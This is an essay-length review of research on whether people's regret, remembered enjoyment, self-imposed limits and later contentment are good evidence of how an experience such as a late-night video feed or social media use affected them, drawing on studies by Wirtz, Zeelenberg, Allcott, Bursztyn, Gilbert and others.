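In *What to Do on Spring Break?* (2003), Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues followed 41 students through their holidays to see whether expected, experienced or remembered enjoyment mattered for the choice of the next one. The students predicted their enjoyment two weeks before leaving and again a few days before. During the trip, a handheld computer prompted them seven times a day to record how they felt. They recalled their enjoyment a few days after returning and again about four weeks after the holiday. A week later, they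 rated from 1 to 7 whether they would take the same holiday again, knowing what they now knew.

Students expected and remembered more enjoyment than they reported while they were away, but they also expected and remembered more irritation, worry and other bad feelings. Wirtz and colleagues suggest that people forget the hours of a holiday when little happens, and so remember the whole as more intense than it was. Scharbert and colleagues found the same pattern in everyday life, where people recalled both more happiness and more anxiety than they had reported. A strongly worded regret may therefore be exaggerated, just as a glowing endorsement may be.

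When Wirtz and colleagues put expected, lived and remembered enjoyment into one statistical model, only remembered enjoyment predicted the wish to repeat the trip. Lived enjoyment was related to that wish, but apparently only through its effect on memory. Expectations also affected the memories, independently of what had happened. Remembered enjoyment was the better predictor even though lived enjoyment was measured much more reliably, from dozens of reports.

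People decide whether to do something again by consulting their memories, so remembered enjoyment would predict the decision even if the memory were badly wrong. The prediction therefore doesn't show that remembered enjoyment is the better measure of how good the holiday was. In the cold-water experiment, students almost always chose the trial they remembered as easier, and for most of them that trial involved more pain. Wirtz and colleagues themselves conclude, sensibly, that people probably often make choices that fail to give them the best experience. Their study also measured whether people said they wanted to repeat the holiday, not whether they did.

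Companies could easily mistake a survey that predicts return visits for one that measures how good the experience was. Suppose a platform finds that people who give high scores on its "worth your time" survey are more likely to come back next month. A product that left people with flattering memories of dull evenings could produce the same result. Mitchell, quoted in an Association for Psychological Science article on holidays, warned that rosy memories may be one reason people repeat past mistakes.

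### Is feeling all that matters?

The cyclists, though, may not have made a mistake. Someone can remember the rain and still be glad to have crossed California by bicycle, because people care about achievement and meaning as well as comfort. A cyclist who now says it hardly rained has a false memory, but one who says it rained constantly and was worth it has made a judgement about what matters, which the diary he kept on the road can't disprove. Researchers can't tell these two apart if they ask only "was it worth it?", so they have good reason to ask people what they felt as well.

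Kahneman and colleagues say early on that they don't endorse Bentham's view of pleasure and pain as the "sovereign masters" of human action, and that their analysis applies only where someone has already decided that feeling is a relevant standard. That decision is easy to make about a colonoscopy, but harder for a bicycle tour or a long conversation with a chatbot about whether to leave one's husband.

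A second reply is that remembering is itself something people experience. A week's safari may supply years of stories, and Mitchell's team concluded that people may go on holiday partly because the anticipation and recollection last longer than the trip. I find no quarrel here with adding up the moments, since 

the pleasure of telling the stories goes into the sum along with the heat and the flies. Kahneman and colleagues use this very example, and treat the safari and the later slide shows as one extended outcome. On this accounting a good memory counts for as long as someone is enjoying it, but it gets no authority over how the safari felt. The same goes for regret. If our viewer spends the morning reproaching herself, that unpleasant hour is a real cost of the evening, even if the evening did her no other harm.

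Including the aftermath makes the sum harder to calculate. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that the method needs periods of life that researchers can measure completely and that don't depend on the periods around them, and that these may be hard to find. A colonoscopy comes close, but an evening on a feed can affect that night's sleep and the next day's work, and may annoy a partner, so nobody can say exactly where its effects stop.

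In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman wrote that he no longer defined well-being by experience alone, because people's goals matter too much to them to be left out. He argued that an account of well-being has to include both how people feel as they live and what they think of their lives. He later said that people seem to want to be satisfied with their lives more than they want to be happy from moment to moment. A committed hedonist could reply that people may want satisfaction and be wrong about what is good for them.

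### Pleasant all evening, regretted the next day

Suppose the viewer has the next day off. She enjoys all ninety minutes, sleeps as long as usual, wakes up rested and still wishes she hadn't watched.

For a hedonist, her regret is very probably mistaken. The evening was pleasant, and the regret was the only bad feeling that followed. She could still be right if she would have enjoyed something else more, such as phoning her sister. But her regret is weak evidence of that, because she has to guess how the call would have felt.

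A desire theorist has to decide whether the user's want for the next video or her want for an early night counts for more, and the answer depends on why she regrets the session. If she has long wanted to be someone who doesn't spend her evenings this way, the regret is good evidence that the session went against a want that matters more to her than the videos did. If the regret rests on a mistake, such as remembering the evening as duller than it was, she might not wish she had stopped if she were fully informed.

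An objective list theorist can agree that the evening was pleasant, count that in its favour, and still say that it contained little friendship, knowledge or achievement. Whether she was worse off depends on what the videos replaced. If they replaced the call to her sister, she may have lost something of value even if the call would have been less fun, and her regret is correct. She lost nothing if she would otherwise have spent those ninety minutes doing nothing, even if she regrets the evening the next morning.

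## The view that regret is a tool for learning, not a record of harm

Functional accounts hold that people feel regret because it helps them change what they do. A viewer who regrets staying up late can benefit if the regret gets her to bed earlier next time, even if she lost nothing by staying up. How strongly people feel regret depends largely on whether they think they could have chosen better and could do so in future. Regret tends to be stronger after bigger losses, but people can strongly regret a small loss or only mildly regret a large one.

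Zeelenberg and Pieters express this idea as "feeling is for doing". They also point out that people can regret a success. In an example they take from the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone, a woman bets on a football match. If she loses, she wishes she had kept her money, but if she wins, she may wish she had staked more. The winning bet left her richer, so her regret makes no sense as a record of harm. It is easier to understand as a push to bet more next time, though doing so may be unwise.

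### From comparison to changed behaviour

The morning after her late night, the viewer compares her evening with one in which she stopped at twenty to eleven. Psychologists call a thought about what might have been a counterfactual. It is upward if the imagined events are better than the real ones, and downward if they are worse. Neal Roese and James Olson proposed that downward counterfactuals comfort people, while upward ones prepare them for similar situations, often by making them feel regret. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Counterfactual Thinking* gives the example of a footballer who thinks she would have scored if she had aimed further left. The thought is unpleasant, but it gives her something to try in the next match.

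The comparison becomes regret only if the viewer blames herself. If a fire alarm had kept her up until midnight, she would be just as tired but have nothing to regret. If she blames the recommendation software for the same lost sleep, Zeelenberg and Pieters would expect her to feel less regret and more anger.

She then wants to undo what she did, but she can't get the evening back the way a shopper can return a coat. Zeelenberg and Pieters suggest that people in this position undo the event mentally by imagining how it could have gone better, which prepares them for the next such choice. The viewer might decide to charge her phone in the kitchen. Or she might make herself feel better without changing anything, perhaps by telling herself she would have slept badly anyway. Zeelenberg and Pieters list many such strategies for managing regret, and call this part of their theory conjectural because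 few researchers had studied it.

Roese, Summerville and Fessel (2007), in *Regret and Behavior*, did not substantively disagree with the theory, but argued that any account of regret must be part of an account of how people regulate their behaviour. If so, regret should be strongest where people still see a chance to put things right. This is called the opportunity principle.

### Bad luck and bad choices

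People can learn from a bad result only if a different way of choosing would have helped. *Regret in Decision Making* (Connolly and Zeelenberg, 2002) proposed decision justification theory, which takes account of this by separating regret over the result (outcome regret) from self-blame for having chosen badly (process regret). For example, a drunk driver who gets home safely has only process regret.

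The theory explains why two people can regret the same loss to different degrees. The economists Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman observed that an investor who loses money on IBM shares can see the loss as beyond her control, since IBM is a conventional choice, while one who loses it on an unconventional company blames herself. Inman and Zeelenberg similarly found that shoppers generally regretted a bad purchase more if they had switched brands than if they had bought their usual one, but a good reason for switching protected them from this added regret.

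Outcome regret can also teach people the wrong lesson. Suppose a woman and her brother are each considering one of these bets:

| | Her bet (sound) | His bet (reckless) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible win | £100, with a 40% chance | £20, with a 90% chance |
| Possible loss | £20, with a 60% chance | £500, with a 10% chance |
| Average result | £28 gained | £32 lost |

She takes her bet and loses £20. She was right to take it, but she feels outcome regret because she would be £20 richer if she hadn't. Her brother takes his and wins £20. He has no outcome to regret, and he will feel process regret only if he stops to think about the £500. Many winners don't, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out (outcome bias). Following their feelings would lead her to give up a good bet and him to repeat a terrible one.

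Repeating the bets doesn't reliably correct the mistake. In ten rounds she will lose about six times and he will lose about once, so anyone who counted regrets without considering the size of each loss would conclude that hers was the worse bet. The same problem can arise with feeds. A user who usually finds nothing of interest but occasionally finds something she treasures may regret most of her sessions and still be better off for having the app. Another may enjoy nine late nights out of ten but be worse off overall because he misses an exam after the tenth.

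### Gamblers who felt no regret

If people use regret to make better choices, those who can't feel it should choose worse. *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 18 healthy people and five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. In each round, a player saw the prizes and odds on two wheels of fortune, chose one, and then rated her feelings from −50 to 50. In some rounds only the chosen wheel spun, while in others both did, so she also saw what she would have got from the other one.

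Healthy players felt bad about losing 50 francs when the other wheel would have won them 200, but were roughly indifferent to the same loss when the other wheel would have lost them 200. Even a win of 50 made them unhappy if they had missed a win of 200. The patients preferred winning to losing, but the other wheel's result did not affect how they felt. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes reacted much as healthy people did.

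On average, the healthy players finished 367 francs up and the patients finished 110 francs down. The healthy players earned far more in the rounds where they could see both wheels (297 francs) than in the other rounds (69 francs), but the patients did not.

To find out why, Camille and colleagues modelled the players' choices. Both groups favoured the wheel with the higher expected value, meaning the average result over many spins. Only the healthy players also tried to avoid future regret, which the researchers represented as

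r = |y₂ − x₁| − |y₁ − x₂|

Here x is a wheel's better result, y is its worse one, and the numbers identify the wheels. The first term is how much a player would miss out on if she picked wheel 2 and got its worse result while wheel 1 gave its better one. The second term is the same for picking wheel 1, so a positive r favours wheel 1. With the sister's bet as wheel 1 and her brother's as wheel 2, r is |−500 − 100| − |−20 − 20| = 560. Someone who dreads the largest possible regret will therefore choose the sister's bet, which is the sound one, although it loses more often. But the formula ignores the odds, so it would favour her bet just as strongly if her brother's had only a one-in-a-million chance of losing.

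The experiment had only five patients, and its design may have exaggerated their difficulty. To give players enough bad outcomes, the researchers arranged the wheels so that the one with the higher expected value won less often. The patients relied on expected value alone and lost money, but this particular game may have put anyone who chose that way at a disadvantage.

It is also unclear whether such patients cannot think about alternatives or just seldom do. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, reports that patients with prefrontal damage come up with fewer counterfactual thoughts on their own, but do as well as healthy people when someone guides them with specific questions.

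### The box with ten tokens

Children seem to need the same kind of prompt before they can feel regret. In *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?* (2014), O'Connor, McCormack and Feeney studied six- and seven-year-olds, because some children that age feel regret and others don't yet. Each child chose between two boxes and found one token, which counted towards stickers. The experimenter then showed the child that the other box held ten. The researchers counted a child as feeling regret if she became sadder after seeing this, but not with another pair of boxes that held one token each.

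The next day the children chose again from the same boxes with the same contents, and had to pay a token to change their choice. A sensible child would pay to get the ten tokens, but not to swap one token for another.

In one experiment, 26 of the 38 children who had felt regret chose sensibly with both pairs, compared with 10 of the 32 who hadn't. In a repeat, the figures were 38 of 61 and 18 of 52, and neither age nor vocabulary explained the difference. Each of the 183 children had missed out on nine tokens, but only 99 felt regret. Regret therefore didn't show how much a child had lost, but it helped predict whether the child would choose sensibly the next day.

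In a further experiment, the researchers asked the children what was in each box just before the second choice. Almost all of them remembered, and 35 of the 36 who had felt regret now switched to the ten tokens, as did 21 of the 24 who hadn't. The question apparently had much the same effect as regret in the earlier experiments, reminding the children of the previous day's result when they needed it. The children without regret were still more likely to waste a token on the pair with equal contents. These experiments don't prove that regret caused the better choices, because children who think more about what they might have had could be both sadder and better at choosing.

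The experiment suggests that when a viewer writes "I wish I hadn't" in the morning, a feed could try sending her a reminder at half past ten that night. This might help her more than feeling bad about it all day.

### What people expect from regret

Much of the research on adults concerns anticipated regret. Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey (2016), in *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior*, combined 81 studies with 45,618 participants, on topics such as vaccination, cancer screening and dangerous driving. People who expected to regret not doing something healthy were more likely to intend to do it, and those who expected to regret doing it were less likely to. Overall, anticipated regret correlated at 0.50 with intentions and at 0.29 with behaviour. In the studies that also measured people's estimates of their risk, anticipated regret correlated much more strongly with intentions (0.47) than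 those estimates did (0.15).

Most of these studies only observed people, so they can't establish that expecting regret changes behaviour. *Regrets?* (2016) reports on three large trials of simple interventions based on anticipated regret, including one with 14,500 members of the public and another with 856 women who had missed a breast screening appointment. None of the interventions significantly increased the behaviour it was meant to encourage. Perhaps people expect to regret missing a screening because they already want to go. Their expected regret would then be good evidence of what they want, even though asking about it doesn't make them go.

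People think regret is useful. Saffrey, Summerville and Roese (2008), in *Praise for Regret*, asked 45 adults how much they agreed with favourable and unfavourable statements about various emotions, on a seven-point scale. For regret, agreement averaged 4.62 with the favourable statements and 3.51 with the unfavourable ones, while for other negative emotions the two were about equal. Then 54 students rated 12 negative emotions on five possible benefits, such as helping people understand themselves or get on with others. Regret had the highest average on all five, although guilt was never significantly lower. Regret's highest rating, 5.94 out of 7, was for keeping people from repeating mistakes or doing harmful things.

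Saffrey and colleagues stress that they measured beliefs about regret, not its effects, but those beliefs still matter to anyone who surveys users. The students described themselves as more prone to regret than a close friend, possibly because they thought this reflected well on them. A user who says she regrets her evening on a feed may likewise be presenting herself as someone with high standards.

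### Regret that changes nothing

Many people regret the same thing for years and keep doing it. Saffrey and colleagues cite research in which people who dwelt more on their regrets were less satisfied with their lives, and *Decision Justification Theory in Depression* (2017) notes that depressed people blame themselves more than healthy people do. Zeelenberg and Pieters surveyed 252 students and found that those more prone to regret also tended to have more negative feelings in general, with a correlation of 0.43. Strong regret may therefore be as much a sign of an unhappy person as of a correctable mistake, and someone who repeatedly goes over the same event may learn nothing new from it.

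Defenders of the functional account can answer that regret may be painful at first and useful later. Zeelenberg and Pieters cite a study by Janet Landman and colleagues in which people who thought about missed opportunities were more depressed and anxious, but also more likely to envision changes in their future lives. This is only a partial answer, because people who envision a change may not make it.

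A better answer is that learning what to do is different from managing to do it. If the viewer writes "I wish I hadn't" twenty mornings in a row, she probably learned what she needed to on the first. She has a self-control problem, and the other nineteen regrets are mostly a further harm it causes. But a defender who gives this answer has to accept that some regret serves no purpose, and that the strength of regret doesn't indicate how much a person still has to learn.

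### What a product team may infer

If the functional account is right, a product team that reads "I wish I hadn't" can infer that the viewer would like to do something differently next time, but not what. She might want to stop earlier, see fewer videos of one kind, or keep the app out of the bedroom. The team should ask her, and then make that change easy. It shouldn't assume she will carry it out unaided, because in the health studies anticipated regret correlated much more strongly with intentions than with behaviour.

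The team can't infer from a user's regret how much the evening harmed her. One user might rate her regret six out of seven because she watched for twenty minutes after promising herself not to. A student who loses an hour's sleep every night and blames the timetable might give a rating of one. If the team added up these scores as measures of harm, it would attend to the wrong person. Comparing a user's regret over one session with her regret over others would be safer, since some people are more prone to regret than others. Even then, she can't see how the evening would have gone if she had chosen differently. *New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) describes findings that people may regret a choice less when they can see what the alternative would have brought, so part of her regret may come from not knowing.

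What she wants for next time can also be mistaken, as when the sister decided to give up a good bet after one loss. If she asks for fewer cookery videos after a dull evening, the company has good reason to show her fewer, because it is her feed and she can change her mind. It has much less reason to conclude that cookery videos are bad for people and show everyone fewer.

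## The view that people's attempts to limit themselves are better evidence than their words

The viewer gives up nothing by writing "I wish I hadn't" in the morning, so many economists would give more weight to what she does about it. If she pays for a lock that closes the app at twenty to eleven, she gives up money and the freedom to change her mind, which she has little reason to do unless she expects to watch for longer than she wants to. Economists call anything people use to restrict their own later choices a commitment device. They also look at what people do after a break. If she spends a month without the app and then uses it less than before, with nothing to stop her going back, that suggests she used to watch more than she wanted.

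### Planning thirty minutes and using forty-five

The usual explanation for such overuse is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available now. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) models this bias as a temptation that people feel while holding their phone but not while planning their day.

Suppose a man decides over breakfast how long to spend on Instagram that evening. The first minute is worth about 6 cents to him, and the value of another minute falls steadily by 0.2 cents per minute, so after half an hour it has reached zero. In the evening, temptation makes every minute seem worth 3 cents more. If x is the number of minutes, he stops where another minute seems worth nothing:

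Planned: 6 − 0.2x = 0, so x = 30

Actual: 6 + 3 − 0.2x = 0, so x = 45

He stays 15 extra minutes, which is the temptation divided by the rate at which the value falls (3 ÷ 0.2). By his breakfast standard, those minutes cost him 22.5 cents, because he would rather have spent them on something else. But the first thirty minutes were worth 90 cents, so although he overuses Instagram, he is still 67.5 cents better off than if he had not opened it.

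If he knows how tempted he will be, he should be willing to pay up to 22.5 cents a night for a lock that stops him at thirty minutes. If he expects a temptation of only 2 cents, he predicts that he will stop at forty minutes, and the lock seems worth only 10 cents. If he expects no temptation, he won't pay anything. Economists call this underestimation of temptation naivety, and it makes someone's refusal to buy a lock poor evidence that he uses the app only as much as he wants.

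Habit formation makes the problem worse because using something today increases the wish to use it tomorrow. Extra minutes tonight therefore lead to more use next week, which multiplies the effect of temptation. Habits aren't bad in themselves, since people also form habits of exercising or practising the piano.

### Locks, bonuses and the figure of 31%

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured these forces in a 2020 experiment. They recruited American adults with Android phones through advertisements that did not mention phone use. The 1,933 people in the final sample spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

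A random quarter of them were offered $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Separately, a random 60% received a feature for setting daily time limits on their apps, but no payment for using it. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. Most of this group could override a limit once they reached it, though some had to wait up to twenty minutes first.

| | Bonus | Limits |
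|---|---|---|
| Use while it was available | 56 minutes a day less (39%) | 22 minutes a day less (16%), over 12 weeks |
| Use later on | 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 in the three after that | Still 19 minutes a day less in the last week |
| Well-being index | Up 0.09 standard deviations | Up 0.04, which could be chance |

The lasting effect of the bonus is the evidence for habit formation, and people's use of the limits is the evidence for self-control problems. Of those who had the limit feature, 89% at some point set a limit that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. On average, they gave up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

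To get from these results to a share of all use, Allcott and colleagues need a model. In the first three weeks the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, and they treat this as the direct effect of temptation. They then add the effect of habit. From the rate at which the bonus effect faded, their model implies that a lasting cut of one minute a day weakens the habit enough to cut about another 0.49 minutes, which weakens it further, and so on:

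24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

Since 48 minutes is 31% of 153, they conclude that people would use these apps 31% less if they had no self-control problems.

So only about half of the 31% comes directly from the effect of the limits, and the rest depends on the model of habit. That model predicts that the limits would work better as old habits faded, but their effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that habits may respond differently to payments and to limits, or that people lost some motivation. On the other hand, they assume that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely because people could override them, and most of their alternative estimates are higher than 31%. The directly measured 16% is the safer estimate, though it is probably too low for people like these participants.

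Participants' attempts to limit their phone use largely agreed with what they said they wanted. Before the experiment, more than half said they used their phones too much. By participants' own later reports, both the bonus and the limits did two to three times as much good for those who had expressed more interest in cutting down. People who said they wanted to use their phones less also tended to set tighter limits and to value the feature more, so their statements predicted their choices even when limiting themselves meant giving something up.

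In one respect, participants' words were more accurate than their behaviour. They heard about the bonus three weeks before it began, and cutting down early would have made the paid weeks easier. They hardly cut down in advance, but they correctly predicted that the bonus would have a lasting effect on their use, which shows that they understood habits. A researcher who watched only their behaviour would have concluded that they didn't.

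Participants may also have set limits to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Mariana Carrera and colleagues showing that people sometimes accept commitment devices for that reason, or because they are confused about the choice. They reply that their own participants kept renewing their limits for twelve weeks, long after any novelty should have worn off. This is a good answer to the worry about confusion, but a weaker one to the worry about pleasing the researchers, because the surveys had encouraged people to set limits that matched the screen time they called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature without that encouragement would have had a smaller effect.

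### Leaving for a month or more

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay some people to close an account for a while and compare them with people who keep theirs. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned 2,897 people either to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections or to keep their accounts. Those who left spent about an hour less a day on Facebook. They watched more television alone, saw more of their friends and family, knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their subjective well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

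The participants' behavior after the experiment matters more here. Several weeks after their accounts were restored, those who had deactivated Facebook were using it on their phones about a fifth less than the control group. They also wanted less money to give it up again. About four in five said deactivation had been good for them.

Their lower use afterwards doesn't prove that they had been using Facebook too much. A man who misses a month of choir practice may also go less often afterwards, because he has lost the habit and perhaps some friends, not because he used to sing too much. Lower use is evidence of earlier overuse only if people also think the change is an improvement, which the researchers learned by asking them. So although economists turned to behaviour because they distrusted what people said, in this case they still need people's statements to interpret it.

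The fall in the price is more informative. Economists often estimate the value of a free product from how much people would have to be paid to give it up. If a month's absence lowers that amount, the first price must have reflected something besides the product's lasting value, such as a habit or a mistaken idea of life without it. The participants who had left knew more about that life when they named their second price, which fits the view that later verdicts are better informed.

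In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report a much larger experiment they ran with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. Afterwards they asked everyone how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

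| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where this would move the median user | From the 50th percentile to the 52.4th | From the 50th percentile to the 51.6th |
| Freed time that went to other phone apps | About three-quarters | All of it |

The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes they had tested. Women aged 18 to 24 improved most from leaving Instagram, by 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

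*Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, discusses the size of these effects. On average, the changes were equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram had about 15%.

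These effects are small, but people who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, some of them very similar, so the experiment did not compare life with social media to life without it. If the viewer replaced one video feed with another and still watched until midnight, we wouldn't expect her to feel much better in the morning. The theory doesn't predict large effects either. In the experiment with limits, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that overuse cost the average participant about 22 cents a day. The cost can be small even when a person wastes many hours, because what he would otherwise have been doing may be only slightly better.

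Withdrawal may also explain small effects, because people who have just given up a habit may feel restless and irritable for a while. The 2020 election study reduces this problem. Its final survey began as the six weeks ended and covered only the past four, so it left out most people's first days away. But the study can't show what would happen after a year, when people might have found better uses for their time or might miss friends they had lost touch with.

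People in these experiments know they have left a platform, and they may report feeling better because they think they should. In the election study, the control group also left for a week, so that everyone would believe they were in a study of deactivation, and the questions about mood were a small part of a long survey on politics. Allcott and colleagues still can't rule out that expectations had some influence on the answers. They also can't say much about the keenest users, because fewer than 1% of the people they invited completed the study, and only people willing to leave for $25 a week could join.

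### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

All these experiments took individuals off a platform while most of their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, for everyone to leave together.

The researchers first asked active users how much money they would need to close their accounts for four weeks. To get honest answers, they said that a computer would draw an amount at random, and that a student chosen for the study would close her account and receive that amount if it was above the price she had named. If she asked for more than she needed, she would gain nothing and might miss an offer she would have liked. The researchers then described a larger study, which would go ahead if they recruited two-thirds of the students at her university.

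| Four weeks without the platform | 371 TikTok users | 235 Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and the others stay | She wants $55 | She wants $47 |
| She leaves after the researchers have asked the others to leave too | She wants $39 | She wants $37 |
| All participating students leave, including her | She would pay $24 | She would pay $6 |

These are averages. In the last case, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something to make everyone leave.

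To see how one person can hold both preferences, suppose that a student's well-being is zero when nobody uses TikTok. Write u(1, X) for her well-being if she uses it along with a share X of the other students, and u(0, X) for her well-being if those students use it and she does not. Then

Value to her of staying = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

Value to her of TikTok's existence = u(1, X)

If using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to a user, and being left out while others use it is worth −$79, then staying is worth −24 − (−79) = $55 more to her than leaving. She is right to stay, but she would be better off if TikTok did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It doesn't require weakness of will, and a time limit wouldn't get her out of it.

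This makes her regret ambiguous. Suppose she says at the end of the year that TikTok wasn't worth it. She is probably wrong if she is comparing her year with one in which she alone had left, because she would have missed the jokes and the invitations. But she may be comparing it with a year in which nobody at her university had used TikTok, and then she may well be right. Strictly speaking, only the first comparison can support regret, because leaving alone was the only one of the two she could have chosen. Yet she could have either in mind when she answers a survey question like "was it worth it?" A company that responds to her complaint by helping her leave is assuming she meant the first, and may make her worse off.

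Distaste might explain the students' answers instead. A student might pay to shut TikTok down because she dislikes technology companies or thinks her classmates waste their lives on their phones. To test this, the researchers ran the same experiment on 272 users of navigation apps and found that they put a high positive value on the apps' existence. This shows that the method doesn't always produce negative numbers, and that the students had no general dislike of apps. Some of them may still object to TikTok in particular. Asking users why they stay provides better evidence. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

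The dollar amounts depend on who took part. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join a deactivation study, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. But 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Many students also doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, putting its chance at about 45% on average in the Instagram study. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so the estimates probably overstate its value to students.

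The students' choices and their words didn't match perfectly. While 60% of TikTok users would pay for four weeks without it on campus, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay and 57% said they would prefer a world without it. Some TikTok users may want a month's break but not a permanent end, but that wouldn't explain the Instagram results. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the two measures are strongly correlated across individuals, so each provides some evidence of who feels trapped, but not a reliable count.

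### Does heavy use show that people are satisfied?

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, a method known as revealed preference. A defender of social media can use this method to argue that people who open an app every day and want $55 to give it up for a month must be getting something from it, whatever they say in surveys.

The defender can also point out that few people restrain themselves unprompted. Before the experiment with limits, only 5% of the people surveyed were using any app to limit their phone use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song find this puzzling because so many of their participants used the limits they were offered. They suggest that people may not know about such tools or may find them too easy to evade, but also that the experiment may have exaggerated demand for limits, or that the wasted time may not be worth much. Either of the last two explanations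 would support the defender.

In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) accept part of the defence. They estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, but cite estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. Like the man with his forty-five minutes, people can use a product more than they would like and still gain from it overall. They warn that the experiment took place before short video feeds became so common, so the cost of overuse may have changed.

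But estimates of a platform's worth to its users are usually based on how much people would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stays. In a trap, that amount includes compensation for being left out, a harm the platform itself creates. By this measure, the average TikTok user in the campus study gains $55 a month from a product she would pay $24 to be rid of. So heavy use shows that opening the app seemed better to her than not opening it at the time, with her friends still there, but not that she would have chosen that much use in advance or that she is glad the app exists.

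Attempts at restraint are open to a similar doubt. The limits that people set in the experiment would have reduced their earlier use by an average of 53 minutes a day, but actual use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people kept overriding their limits. Some of those overrides were surely lapses, and an economist who defines overuse as anything beyond what people would choose in advance will count most of them that way. But a man who sets a limit at breakfast might override it that evening to look at photographs his sister has just sent of her new baby. He didn't know in the morning that she would send them, so he has better information when he overrides the limit than when he set it. People can also restrain themselves too much and regret that later. The man's phone log records both decisions, but someone would have to ask him which one he stands by.

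## Whether later contentment shows benefit or the mind's defence of what happened

If asked which decision he stands by, the man may well say he is glad he stayed up with his sister's photographs. Perhaps they were worth it, but he can't change how he spent the evening, and people are good at making peace with what they can't change. If he would have been just as glad after half an hour of videos he barely remembers, his answer is poor evidence that the photographs did him any good.

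### How people make the best of things

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) uses the term "psychological immune system" for the mostly unnoticed ways in which people make themselves feel better about what has happened to them, such as rationalising it, blaming someone else or finding some benefit in it. A woman who doesn't win the lottery, for example, may think of four good reasons why she never wanted to. These defences work best when nobody examines them. A man who has convinced himself that he never loved the wife who left him may stop believing it when a friend reminds him of the 47 love sonnets he wrote her.

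People don't notice themselves doing this, so they don't expect it and overestimate how long a bad event will upset them. Gilbert and colleagues call this oversight immune neglect. In 1994 they asked 57 people leaving a polling station in Texas how happy they would be a month after the election for governor if their candidate lost. George W. Bush beat Ann Richards, and a month later the researchers reached 25 of them by telephone. Before the election, Richards's supporters had rated their happiness at 5.0 out of 7. They had expected it to fall to 4.1 if she lost, but it was now 5.3. Their opinion of Bush as a governor had also risen, from 2.9 to 3.6, although they had expected it to stay the same and he hadn't yet taken office.

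Something similar could happen when an app forces a redesign on its users. If they like it better a month later, the redesign may be good, or they may have warmed to it because they were stuck with it.

The voters may also have been happy because they had stopped thinking about the election. Gilbert and colleagues therefore ran experiments on events that people could hardly have forgotten. In one, students opened an envelope and read that they belonged to the dullest of three personality types. Some then learned that a computer program had classified them, and others that two experienced clinicians had. Five minutes later, students with a high opinion of themselves rated their happiness at 5.3 out of 7 if the judgement came from the computer, which is easier to dismiss, and 3.8 if it came from the clinicians. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, did not expect the computer's judgement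 to hurt any less. But the groups were tiny, with only five of the students with a high opinion of themselves hearing from the clinicians, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

In another experiment, women read a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated when a playpen collapsed. In one version nobody was at fault, and readers' fear and worry rose by 1.3 points on a nine-point scale. In the other, the babysitter had forgotten the safety catch and gone to watch soap operas, and the rise was only 0.1. Women who had seen just a summary expected a rise of more than two points from either story. Gilbert and colleagues think that having someone to blame lets readers keep believing the world is safe and fair. But the baby in the second version also had severe brain damage and only two or three years to live, which could have changed readers' feelings for reasons unrelated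 to blame.

If these results hold up, how bad people feel afterwards depends partly on whether they have a good excuse. Two viewers might lose the same hour of sleep, and the one who can tell herself she'd had an awful day at work will mind it less.

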